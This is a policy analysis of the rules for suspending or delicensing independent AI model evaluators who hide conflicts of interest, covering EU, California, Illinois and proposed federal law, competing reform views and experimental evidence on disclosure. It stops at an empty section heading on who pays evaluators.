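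The words "no longer meets" could raise the same problem as "material change", since a body with a hidden shareholder may never have met the requirements. But the national authority can also act on a failure to fulfil obligations, whenever the failure began. If it refuses to act against a body that does not qualify, the Commission can eventually suspend or withdraw the designation itself.

The Act also requires the body to inform its clients within ten days of a sanction. The authority must assess how the sanction affects the certificates the body has issued and report its findings within three months. It must also make the body suspend or withdraw any certificate that was "unduly issued".

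Other certificates can remain valid after a suspension or withdrawal. After a suspension, for example, they remain valid if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and sets a timetable for fixing the problems. After a withdrawal, they can remain valid for another nine months if the authorities in the developer's country confirm that there is no such risk and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems. That body must finish its own assessment within 12 months, and those authorities can extend the certificates three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

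The Act does not define "unduly issued", so it is unclear whether an evaluator's undisclosed tie to the developer is enough to invalidate a certificate. For example, one member of a team of eight might have owned shares in the developer, while the other seven did most of the work. The system might be safe, and the developer might not have known about the shares. An authority could reasonably order a new assessment before cancelling the certificate, or cancel it immediately because nobody can be sure how much that person influenced the result.

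### California

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write procedures by 1 January 2028 for deciding whether to suspend or terminate an IVO's designation. According to the final text in GovBuddy, the procedures must take into account "material misrepresentations" in an IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures, among other factors. They must also take into account conflicts of interest that impair the IVO's independence, and conduct that reasonably calls into question its integrity, objectivity or competence.

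Because the list mentions the application, SB 813 avoids the EU's problem with ties hidden from the start. However, an omission may not count as a misrepresentation. An IVO that falsely answers "none" when the agency asks about shareholdings has made a misrepresentation, but one that leaves out a tie the form didn't ask about may not have. In that case, the agency would have to rely on the broader wording about integrity or impaired independence. Much will therefore depend on how precisely the agency writes its forms.

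The agency must consider these faults, but the law doesn't require it to suspend an IVO. The law also doesn't specify how quickly the agency can act or how an IVO can respond, so the agency will have to decide both. Before it does, it must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which means staff of the companies that IVOs assess will be consulted on how the state can suspend IVOs.

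A suspended IVO could go on evaluating models, because the status is optional. It could also go on conducting AB 1405 audits if it remained on the separate register for them. Suspension would mainly harm its reputation, but that harm may still be serious if developers and insurers come to treat the designation as a mark of quality.

Removal from the AB 1405 register will have a much larger effect, because unregistered auditors are not allowed to do the work the law covers. According to the final text in CalMatters, any violation by a registered auditor is grounds for removal and for referral to the state's attorney general or another enforcement authority.

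Before removing an auditor, the agency must give them written notice of its reasons and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. An auditor who didn't have the alleged tie can contest the removal, but it is less clear how one who did could cure a past violation. They could sell their shares in the company and let someone else redo the audit, but they can't make the original audit independent. The agency will prescribe the procedure and could decide which violations are curable.

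AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to disclose their ties, so hiding one isn't a violation in itself. Conducting an audit despite a prohibited tie is a violation, and it would also make the auditor's signed statement of compliance false.

The agency may investigate after receiving a misconduct report, but the law does not clearly allow it to start an investigation without one. Auditors must keep the documents supporting their audits for ten years, which should help the agency check an old complaint. Auditors may not punish employees who report them, which matters because colleagues may be the only people who know about a conflict of interest.

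Licensed accountants go through a different process. If the agency decides that an accountant has violated the law, it must notify both the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. It is unclear from the text whether the agency can remove the accountant from the register in the meantime.

AB 1405 does not provide for temporary suspension, and it does not cover audits that a removed auditor has already completed. A company that used such an audit to show compliance with another state law would have to check that law to find out whether it needs a new audit.

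### Illinois

Illinois law sets conditions for auditors but does not create a licence or a register, so there is no authorisation to suspend. The law penalises developers instead. A large developer that does not have the required independent audit, or does not publish a compliant audit report, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case.

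If an auditor leaves a team member's conflict out of the audit report, the developer may be liable for publishing an incomplete report, even though the auditor deceived it. The Act's good-faith exception for misleading statements about risk does not cover the contents of the audit report. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so a court would probably be lenient with a developer that had made proper enquiries, and the attorney general might not sue.

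The auditor would face no penalty under the Act. The developer could sue for breach of contract, and other developers might stop hiring the auditor, but the auditor could legally audit a different developer the following week. But the threat of a fine gives developers a reason to question auditors carefully about their ties before hiring them. Neither Californian law gives developers an equivalent incentive.

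### Proposed licences in the United States

The strictest sanction is in a bill before Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broad AI law. *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would have required the largest developers to hire IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split up the draft because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it.

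The licensing provisions are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that a combined package could be eligible for a floor vote in December.

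The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the licensing power to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on IVOs, including conflict-of-interest requirements and a list of findings that require revocation of a licence. The bill specifies several of these findings, including that a material change has compromised the IVO's independence from the AI industry. Because this covers the whole industry and not only the developer under assessment, a large new grant from any AI company might be enough to require revocation.

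Like the EU's rule for model evaluations, this finding depends on a change, so it does not easily cover a tie that an IVO hid when it applied. The Under Secretary must also revoke a licence if the IVO's plan is materially misleading. But the plan mostly describes testing methods, subcontractors and the technical qualifications of staff, so an undisclosed shareholding would not necessarily make it misleading.

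The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that fails to comply with its obligations under section 5 of the bill, which forbids an IVO to *knowingly* make a material misrepresentation or omission in a report. Each report must also contain a signed certification that the IVO is free from conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them. An IVO that knows about a disqualifying tie and signs anyway would therefore probably have to lose its licence. One that overlooked an employee's shares might be able to keep it, although the Under Secretary could add stricter grounds for revocation, since the bill's list is not exhaustive.

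The Under Secretary would have to revoke the authorisation, but only after making the finding, and the bill sets no time limit for this. It provides for expert panels to advise on revocation, which could make decisions better informed but slower. The Under Secretary would also have plenty of other work, including reviewing developers' safety incident reports and updating the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

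The bill's licensing provisions don't describe a hearing for the IVO, but general federal law would probably apply. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The agency can skip this step if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An IVO that deliberately concealed a tie might therefore not get a chance to comply first, although it could still defend itself in the proceedings.

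The June draft expressly allowed the regulator to suspend or "otherwise discipline" an IVO as well as revoke its licence, whereas the FRONTIER Act's licensing provisions mention only corrective action and loss of the licence. The Under Secretary might still be able to create a suspension procedure under the general power to make rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft from Rep. Trahan's office stated that licences "may be revoked" for material failures of independence, but the draft itself would have required the regulator to revoke the licence after such a finding.

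The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed IVO only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period would need an annual compliance audit by an outside firm, but that firm would not need a licence. As in Illinois, the government would have no authorisation to revoke if the firm hid a conflict.

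The bill makes IVOs immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed while licensed. An IVO that hid a conflict of interest and lost its licence a year later would apparently remain immune for its earlier work. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's fines for violations of section 5 apply to developers, so losing its licence would be the main penalty for an IVO.

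The bill does not automatically cancel an IVO's assessments when its authorisation is suspended or ended, but the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This remedy is simpler than the EU's rules on certificates and suits a system in which assessors already report at least every six months.

Several states have considered licences of their own. Ohio has a bill, HB 628, as does Minnesota, SF 4636. Virginia's legislature took up SB 384 but enacted only a study.

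### The sanctions compared

| Rule | Who decides | Must they act? | Covers a tie hidden from the start? | Evaluator's chance to respond | Past work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | AI Office or Commission | No | Yes | Under general EU law | No specific rule |
| EU model evaluations | Commission | No | Not clearly | Under general EU law | No specific rule |
| EU notified bodies | National authority | Yes, once it finds a failure | Yes | Before the decision | Authority reviews certificates |
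| California IVOs, SB 813 | State agency | No | Yes, if the misstatement is material | Left to the agency | No specific rule |
| California register, AB 1405 | State agency | No | Only if the tie was prohibited | Written notice and a chance to cure or contest | No specific rule |
| Illinois annual audits | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | No specific rule |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Yes, once a listed finding is made | Probably, if the IVO knew | Under general federal law | New assessment possible |

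None of these rules suspends an evaluator automatically or sets a deadline for suspension. In each case, an official must first decide that something went wrong. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to automatic suspension because the official would have no discretion after making that finding, but the bill prescribes permanent loss of a licence instead of a temporary suspension during an investigation.

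Some authorities could introduce immediate suspension without new legislation. California's agency could include it in the procedures it must write for IVOs, and the European Commission could include it in its terms of appointment for experts who test models. The AI Office could treat a short suspension as an "appropriate measure" against a panel member, though it would normally have to hear the member first. There is much less scope for immediate suspension from California's audit register, because AB 1405 requires notice and a chance to respond before removal and doesn't mention suspension.

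## Four views on how strict the rules should be

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that evaluators should declare their ties, but they disagree about what else the rules should do. Some would manage declared ties case by case, and others would forbid the most serious ones. A third group wants a public licence that evaluators lose if they hide a tie, and a fourth thinks governments should wait until the profession has agreed on standards. Many people combine these positions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, supports wider disclosure, new ways of paying auditors and a body that can revoke their credentials.

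### Declare and manage

AI evaluation is a young field, and the people who know the most advanced systems best have often worked for the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate such systems. It argues that excluding every expert who owns shares in a developer could leave too few qualified auditors, but that admitting them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest.

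Its ban on direct equity therefore applies only to the lead auditor, who is responsible for the whole audit's scope and conclusions. The lead auditor should also disclose indirect conflicts. Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and firms would keep auditing separate from consulting.

Even the ban for lead auditors is hard to apply in some cases. Many companies that develop advanced AI are in stock market indices, so an auditor with an ordinary index fund may own a small part of the company they are auditing. Other developers are still private, so a former employee who becomes an auditor may be unable to sell their shares quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* leaves the detailed rules for such cases to later work.

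Cooling-off periods are also negotiable. If a long one would exclude too many people, someone who recently left a developer could join the audit as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. Any departure from best practice would need a justification and a prominent disclosure. Elena, the hypothetical evaluator who left the developer's safety team nine months ago, could perhaps run one set of tests but not lead the assessment.

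Kalkar and colleagues share the general approach. They want the rules to treat bias as "a foreseeable condition to manage" rather than rely on credentials or separate offices to prevent it. A small evaluator could meet the requirements with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, without a compliance department.

But they are stricter about shares. Following earlier work by Conrad Stosz and colleagues, they would recuse anyone who owns direct equity in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does. Elena's husband owns shares in the developer, so she could not work on the assessment at all. They would also forbid evaluators to sell advice to the companies they assess. US law has placed similar limits on financial auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

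Bak-Coleman makes the most detailed objection, arguing that evaluators can comply with a disclosure standard and still be badly compromised. He criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, which requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts such as financial dependence. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

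He illustrates the gaps with an invented case in which a brother and sister start an AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave away. The brother also worries that a harsh report would lose him future evaluations.

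Supporters of disclosure can close most of these gaps with a better form. A general clause like the EU's, which covers any interest that may reasonably seem to compromise independence, would catch the job offer and probably the sister's shares. Bans can have the same gaps, since a ban on owning shares would also miss the sister's shares unless it covered siblings.

The worry about future evaluations is harder to deal with. Every evaluator who needs a developer's permission has this worry, so declaring it doesn't help readers distinguish between them.

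There is also reason to be a little wary when evaluators ask for flexibility, since they naturally prefer rules that let them keep working. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which evaluate AI systems, although not every author endorses every claim. But the same proposal would create an oversight body with the power to fine auditors, so it would not leave them unsupervised.

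### Cut the tie

Disclosing that an evaluator depends on a developer for its income doesn't make the evaluator less dependent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) illustrates this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars from consulting for the energy company Enron while also auditing it. Koivula and Tlaie write that the firm ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. They argue that dependence can erode scrutiny even when nobody commits fraud.

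Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers stop choosing and paying their own assessors. The leading companies would instead contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund, with each giving, for instance, 0.05% of its capital investment in general-purpose AI. In July 2025 that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to the average audit fees of large listed companies in the US.

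An independent nonprofit would run the fund. It would decide which assessors qualify, then choose and pay one for each job. An assessor that worked with a single company would have to rotate off after a set period, and assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

This version of the fund would rely on voluntary contributions from the companies. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, could convene the founding members and provide the first money. A company that disliked its assessments might stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues point to a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover the board's first six years, but the board still relies on Meta for more money.

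They therefore want a law that makes companies pay in advance, as the US already does in other fields. Public companies pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products.

Under this proposal, evaluators would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. The fund's administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate plans. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. That money could be useful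 if a hidden tie came to light after a test.

The most direct way to prevent a conflict of interest is to ban the tie that causes it. Illinois bans financial interests between an auditor and a developer even when they are disclosed, which implies that its legislators thought disclosure was not enough. In California, the limits in AB 1405 on moving between auditors and the companies they audit are meant to prevent collusion, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis of the bill. A ban also saves readers from having to judge how much a tie may have distorted the results.

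Some developers accept much of this reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, and Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when announcing this arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture have also each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That partnership may be a bigger problem than the evaluation fee.

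METR, which relies mainly on donations, shows that evaluators can operate without developers' fees. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donor funding also leaves developers to choose who evaluates them. Experts have raised concerns that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

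The best objection to the pooled fund is that developers would still control access, so an evaluator with a guaranteed fee may still go easy on them to keep access. Supporters would reply that a fund backed by law should come with a legal right of access. Illinois already entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, and Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that would make binding decisions on access disputes. This reply does not work for a voluntary fund, because a developer could refuse access and leave.

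Supporters also have little evidence from comparable schemes. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests studying payment by insurers or regulators, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. But it recommends no payment model because the evidence is limited, and it calls for urgent research and progress by the end of 2026. The biggest arrangements announced since its publication, including Anthropic's with Accenture, were still made by the developers themselves.

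### License and sanction

Bans and disclosure rules both need someone to enforce them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls licensing auditors "the bare minimum" for a credible auditing system. He was criticising a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would not require auditors to be licensed (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Without licences, Bullock argues, auditors will compete to sell developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic may trust itself to choose good auditors, but he doubts that it trusts OpenAI to do the same.

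Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, and its allies make a related argument about who is qualified to test AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, in a letter quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813, complained that there were no reliable standards for who may test advanced AI. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. He wants verifiers to prove their expertise and stay independent of the companies they assess.

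Fathom also appeals to public opinion. In its own survey, which Kalkar and colleagues cite, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, and 56% would trust independent experts to develop guardrails for AI. This is weak evidence for any particular rule, because most respondents had probably never heard of these organisations before the survey. People can also like the idea of independent experts without having a view on when an expert should lose a licence.

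The size of the penalty is a better argument. An evaluator that breaks a voluntary standard may lose some of its reputation, and one that breaks a contract may lose a client. If the law requires developers to use licensed evaluators, an evaluator that loses its licence can no longer do that work for any developer. The FRONTIER Act would have this effect for the largest developers, but SB 813 does not, because the status it offers is optional. Ohio's HB 628 is also voluntary, though the state could revoke an evaluator's licence if ties to the AI industry compromised its independence or if its methods became obsolete.

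A licence deters evaluators from hiding ties only if they think someone might find out. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the June 2026 draft of the federal bill would have given the Commerce Department's AI centre $100 million a year for work that included setting standards and overseeing evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body inspect some evaluations at random, along with those that have serious consequences or attract credible complaints. The random checks matter most for conflicts of interest, because developers rarely have reason to complain about an evaluator who is too lenient.

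Licensing bills also offer evaluators legal protection in return. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the June draft would have shielded licensed evaluators from lawsuits, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. There is a reasonable case for this protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors are much smaller than the companies they assess, and may turn down the riskiest systems if one mistake could bankrupt them. It recommends protecting only auditors who follow established best practices, and only if the auditor or the developer remains liable. The FRONTIER Act's immunity, which would apparently outlast the licence, does not fit that recommendation well.

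The most serious objection is that the official who grants the licence can end an evaluator's business, and could use that power to punish it for an inconvenient finding. Nearly every experienced evaluator has some tie to the industry, so an undeclared conflict would be a convenient pretext. Bullock raises a similar concern about other parts of the federal bill, and accepts that even people who take safety seriously might want to limit powers that a president could abuse against a disfavoured AI company.

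*Frontier AI Auditing* tries to address this by giving the job to a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, but the body itself would accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke their credentials. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that none controlled it, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Kalkar and colleagues also think it may be wise to insulate such a body from political shifts and government salary caps. This design would make political abuse less likely, but a private body that can end people's careers also needs fair procedures. Creating such a body for the US would take an act of Congress.

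### Wait

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 two weeks before it became law. In a letter, the BSA (2026) called the bill "premature", arguing that California was about to start approving outside verifiers before it had decided which uses of AI need them or what an audit should examine.

The BSA's main concern is that customers and courts are likely to treat a state designation as a sign of quality, even though the bill did not require applicants to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. An evaluator with an excellent conflict-of-interest policy could still be bad at testing AI. The BSA also objected to a provision that makes audits relevant in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, because companies might feel they had to buy an audit to protect themselves.

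The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations had objected to AB 1405 on similar grounds. They described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures, rules of professional conduct or enough resources for complex audits. The Frontier Model Forum, a developers' group, reports that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that, without technical standards, assessors' tests differ so much that their results are hard to compare. Both groups represent companies that would rather not face more mandatory audits, but many evaluators would agree with this description of the field.

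Another argument for waiting is that states will take different approaches. TechNet, one of the associations, warned that companies could face conflicting best practices from California, Ohio and Connecticut. Connecticut enacted a pilot in May 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations.

The BSA wants governments to rely on international standards and accreditation, and to require companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems. International standards are further along than critics sometimes suggest. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. But checking a company's procedures is different from testing whether its newest model can help someone build a weapon. Impact assessments have a more basic problem, since the company is again judging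 itself.

The industry groups' letter on AB 1405 also contains much of the case against waiting. The groups ask for auditors who are independent, bound by standards and subject to legal consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee quotes this in its analysis and concludes that the main obstacle to mandatory audits is the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them. If so, waiting for the profession to mature before creating the framework could take a very long time.

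Rules on conflicts of interest also need less preparation than rules on testing. An authority can ask an evaluator whether she owns shares in a model's developer before anyone agrees on how to measure the model's ability to deceive people. Kalkar and colleagues propose a staged approach, in which an authority first checks what it can already verify, such as expertise and quality procedures, and adds requirements for testing methods as researchers validate them. This would partly answer the BSA's objection, provided the authority made clear that designation did not yet mean it had approved the evaluator's methods.

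Anthropic's position has changed a lot. In 2024 it argued that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that nobody yet knew the right standards and the way to find them was to experiment. By June 2026 it wanted mandatory evaluation of the most advanced models. Its proposal that month called for evaluators with no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest among their reviewers. It also suggested pooled or government funding and exploring a licensing system for evaluators.

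The draft bill that Politico published in October is less strict. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would make evaluation compulsory but leave the decision about who is fit to do it for later.

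Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a starting point. He said the company would soon propose requirements for evaluators and was still considering how to stop developers from seeking out a lenient one, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino also wants to make it clearer that states could set their own standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, partly because an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

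### Where the views part

The case for declaring and managing ties depends on disclosure doing some good, either because evaluators take more care when their ties are public or because readers discount the findings by about the right amount. If neither happens, a register of interests is mostly paperwork, and it would be better to ban shares and change who pays. If disclosure works well, a ban excludes scarce experts for little benefit. The case for licences also depends on disclosure working, since there is little point in ending someone's career over an omission that would not have changed how anyone read the results.

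They also disagree about how much appearances should count. *Frontier AI Auditing* judges fees partly by appearances, and considers them too large when they "could reasonably be seen" as threatening an auditor's independence. A ban on owning shares needs no such test, because an evaluator either owns them or doesn't. Friendships and shared political views have no such clear line, and Kalkar and colleagues want more research before anyone writes rules about political or ideological conflicts. Clear definitions matter more when the penalty is severe. An evaluator who declares a friendship unnecessarily on a public register loses a little privacy, but one who could lose their licence for leaving a friendship out needs to know exactly which friendships count.

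Finally, an authority that suspects a hidden tie must decide whether to suspend the evaluator before or after hearing their side. None of the proposals above would suspend someone as soon as an accusation arrives. Even the pause on new assignments that Kalkar and colleagues propose would come only after a review. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted SB 813 to spell out how the state's standards would go through public notice, comment and judicial review, so it would presumably expect at least as much procedure before an evaluator lost its standing. But SecureBio had four business days to test one of OpenAI's models before its release. At that pace, an evaluator with a hidden tie could finish the work before a hearing began, but suspending an innocent evaluator before the hearing could leave the model without an outside test.

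## Does disclosure make evaluators less biased?

In experiments, disclosure has improved advice when advisers could still drop the conflict of interest they would have to disclose, and made it worse when they could not. None of these experiments involved AI. In most of them, students or members of the public were paid a few dollars to advise each other about coins, house prices or grids of dots. The best evidence on changing who pays evaluators comes from a much larger trial with pollution auditors in India.

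### When advisers cannot avoid the conflict

The best-known experiment against relying on disclosure is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same name describes it in full. The researchers assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be either advisers or estimators. Estimators saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds each, from three feet away, and earned more the closer their guesses were to the coins' value. Each adviser could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave an estimator written suggestions.

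Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50. Only half of the conflicted group's suggestions came with a note, in large bold type, telling the estimator how the adviser was paid.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16 and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Advisers also wrote down private estimates, and earned a bonus if these were accurate. Compared with these estimates, advisers inflated their suggestions by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed.

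Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, while the suggestions had risen by $4. Their guesses were off by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 when the conflict was hidden.

Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for why disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel free to mislead once they have given a warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied the two explanations in further experiments and argued that both can increase bias.

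Listeners discount conflicted advice too little, because they rarely know how strongly the conflict affects a particular adviser. Numbers also influence people even after a warning. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the suggestions. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah accept that disclosure would probably work if advisers and listeners were fully rational and informed.

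One weakness of the coin experiment is that most people undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the true value. When the conflict was disclosed, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for all four houses, which gave the adviser a reputation to protect, and copied out the disclosure by hand to make it hard to miss.

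The result was much the same. Advisers inflated their suggestions by about $31,000 when the conflict was hidden and $52,000 when it was disclosed, on houses that had sold for $175,000 to $200,000. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly more this time, but still not enough, and earned over a third less than those who did not know about the conflict. In both experiments, participants learned the true values in the later rounds. This did not help the estimators either, though they had only two or three such rounds in which to improve.

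Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* reports six experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain. Their *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018) found that people worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. This pressure probably matters more between a doctor and a patient than between an evaluator and the readers of a published report, but it could matter when a regulator works closely with an evaluator for months.

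Cain warns against concluding from the coin and house experiments that disclosure generally does harm. Disclosure should help people who know how much to discount the advice they get, such as institutional investors or experienced managers in government agencies. A student who sees a jar of coins for ten seconds has much less basis for judging that.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can turn down a conflict of interest, which they could not do in the coin and house experiments. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew exactly how many were filled. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within ten. A conflicted adviser earned $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high.

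In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, the advisers had no choice about the conflict, and disclosure again made their advice more biased. They overstated the number of dots by 29 on average when the conflict was hidden and by 92 when they had to reveal it.

The second experiment, with 101 pairs, let advisers choose between this conflicted pay and $5 for an accurate guess. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted pay, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of accurate guesses rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who refused the conflicted pay gave an ethical reason, and refusing cost them money on average.

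In a third experiment, 248 university alumni acted as advisers. Without disclosure, 39% accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when advisers could choose whether to disclose. In the voluntary group, all the advisers who refused the conflict disclosed that they had refused it, and 55% of those who accepted it disclosed that they had accepted it.

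| Experiment | Could advisers refuse? | Exaggeration without disclosure | Exaggeration with disclosure | Listeners' earnings without disclosure | Listeners' earnings with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | No | $3.32 | $7.10 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| House prices | No | $31,351 | $51,562 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
| Dots, first | No | 29 dots | 92 dots | $1.37 | $0.65 |
| Dots, second | Yes | 62 dots | 8 dots | $0.71 | $1.73 |
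| Dots, third (compulsory disclosure) | Yes | 57 dots | 23 dots | $1.49 | $2.53 |

The exaggeration figures are averages over all advisers in a condition who could have had a conflict of interest, including those who refused it. The differences in exaggeration are all statistically significant, but the falls in listeners' earnings in the coin experiment and the first dot experiment narrowly miss the usual threshold.

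The results fit together if disclosure works mainly by discouraging people from taking on conflicts. In the third dot experiment, far fewer advisers accepted the conflict when they had to disclose it, but those who did exaggerated by 146 dots, about the same as the 144 when the conflict was hidden. Sah and Loewenstein also think that licensing may be weaker among people who chose their conflict, since they can't tell themselves that they had no alternative.

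This explanation implies that the pressure grows with the size of the tie. Sah and Loewenstein give the example of a doctor who accepts free pens from a drug company. Disclosing the pens would do the doctor little harm, but disclosing a holiday paid for by the company would look terrible, so the doctor has more reason to refuse the larger gift.

Some support comes from outside the laboratory. After the District of Columbia required drug companies to disclose their marketing spending there, including gifts to doctors, that spending tended to fall between 2007 and 2010. The decline doesn't show whether doctors refused gifts or companies stopped offering them, and other changes in those years may have contributed.

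Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratories because the favourable experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In the dot experiments, for example, an adviser who knows the exact answer and gives a different one cannot be making an honest mistake. An evaluator deciding whether a model's odd behaviour amounts to deception can much more easily reach a convenient answer in good faith.

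Reputation may not solve the problem. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with clients who could rate their advisers. Advisers' concern for their ratings reduced the bias only when they did not have to disclose the conflict. In a later review, *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), Sah concludes that the effect of disclosure depends critically on how it changes advisers' behaviour, as well as on what listeners do with the information. She recommends involving third parties and giving people time to deliberate.

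### Changing who pays

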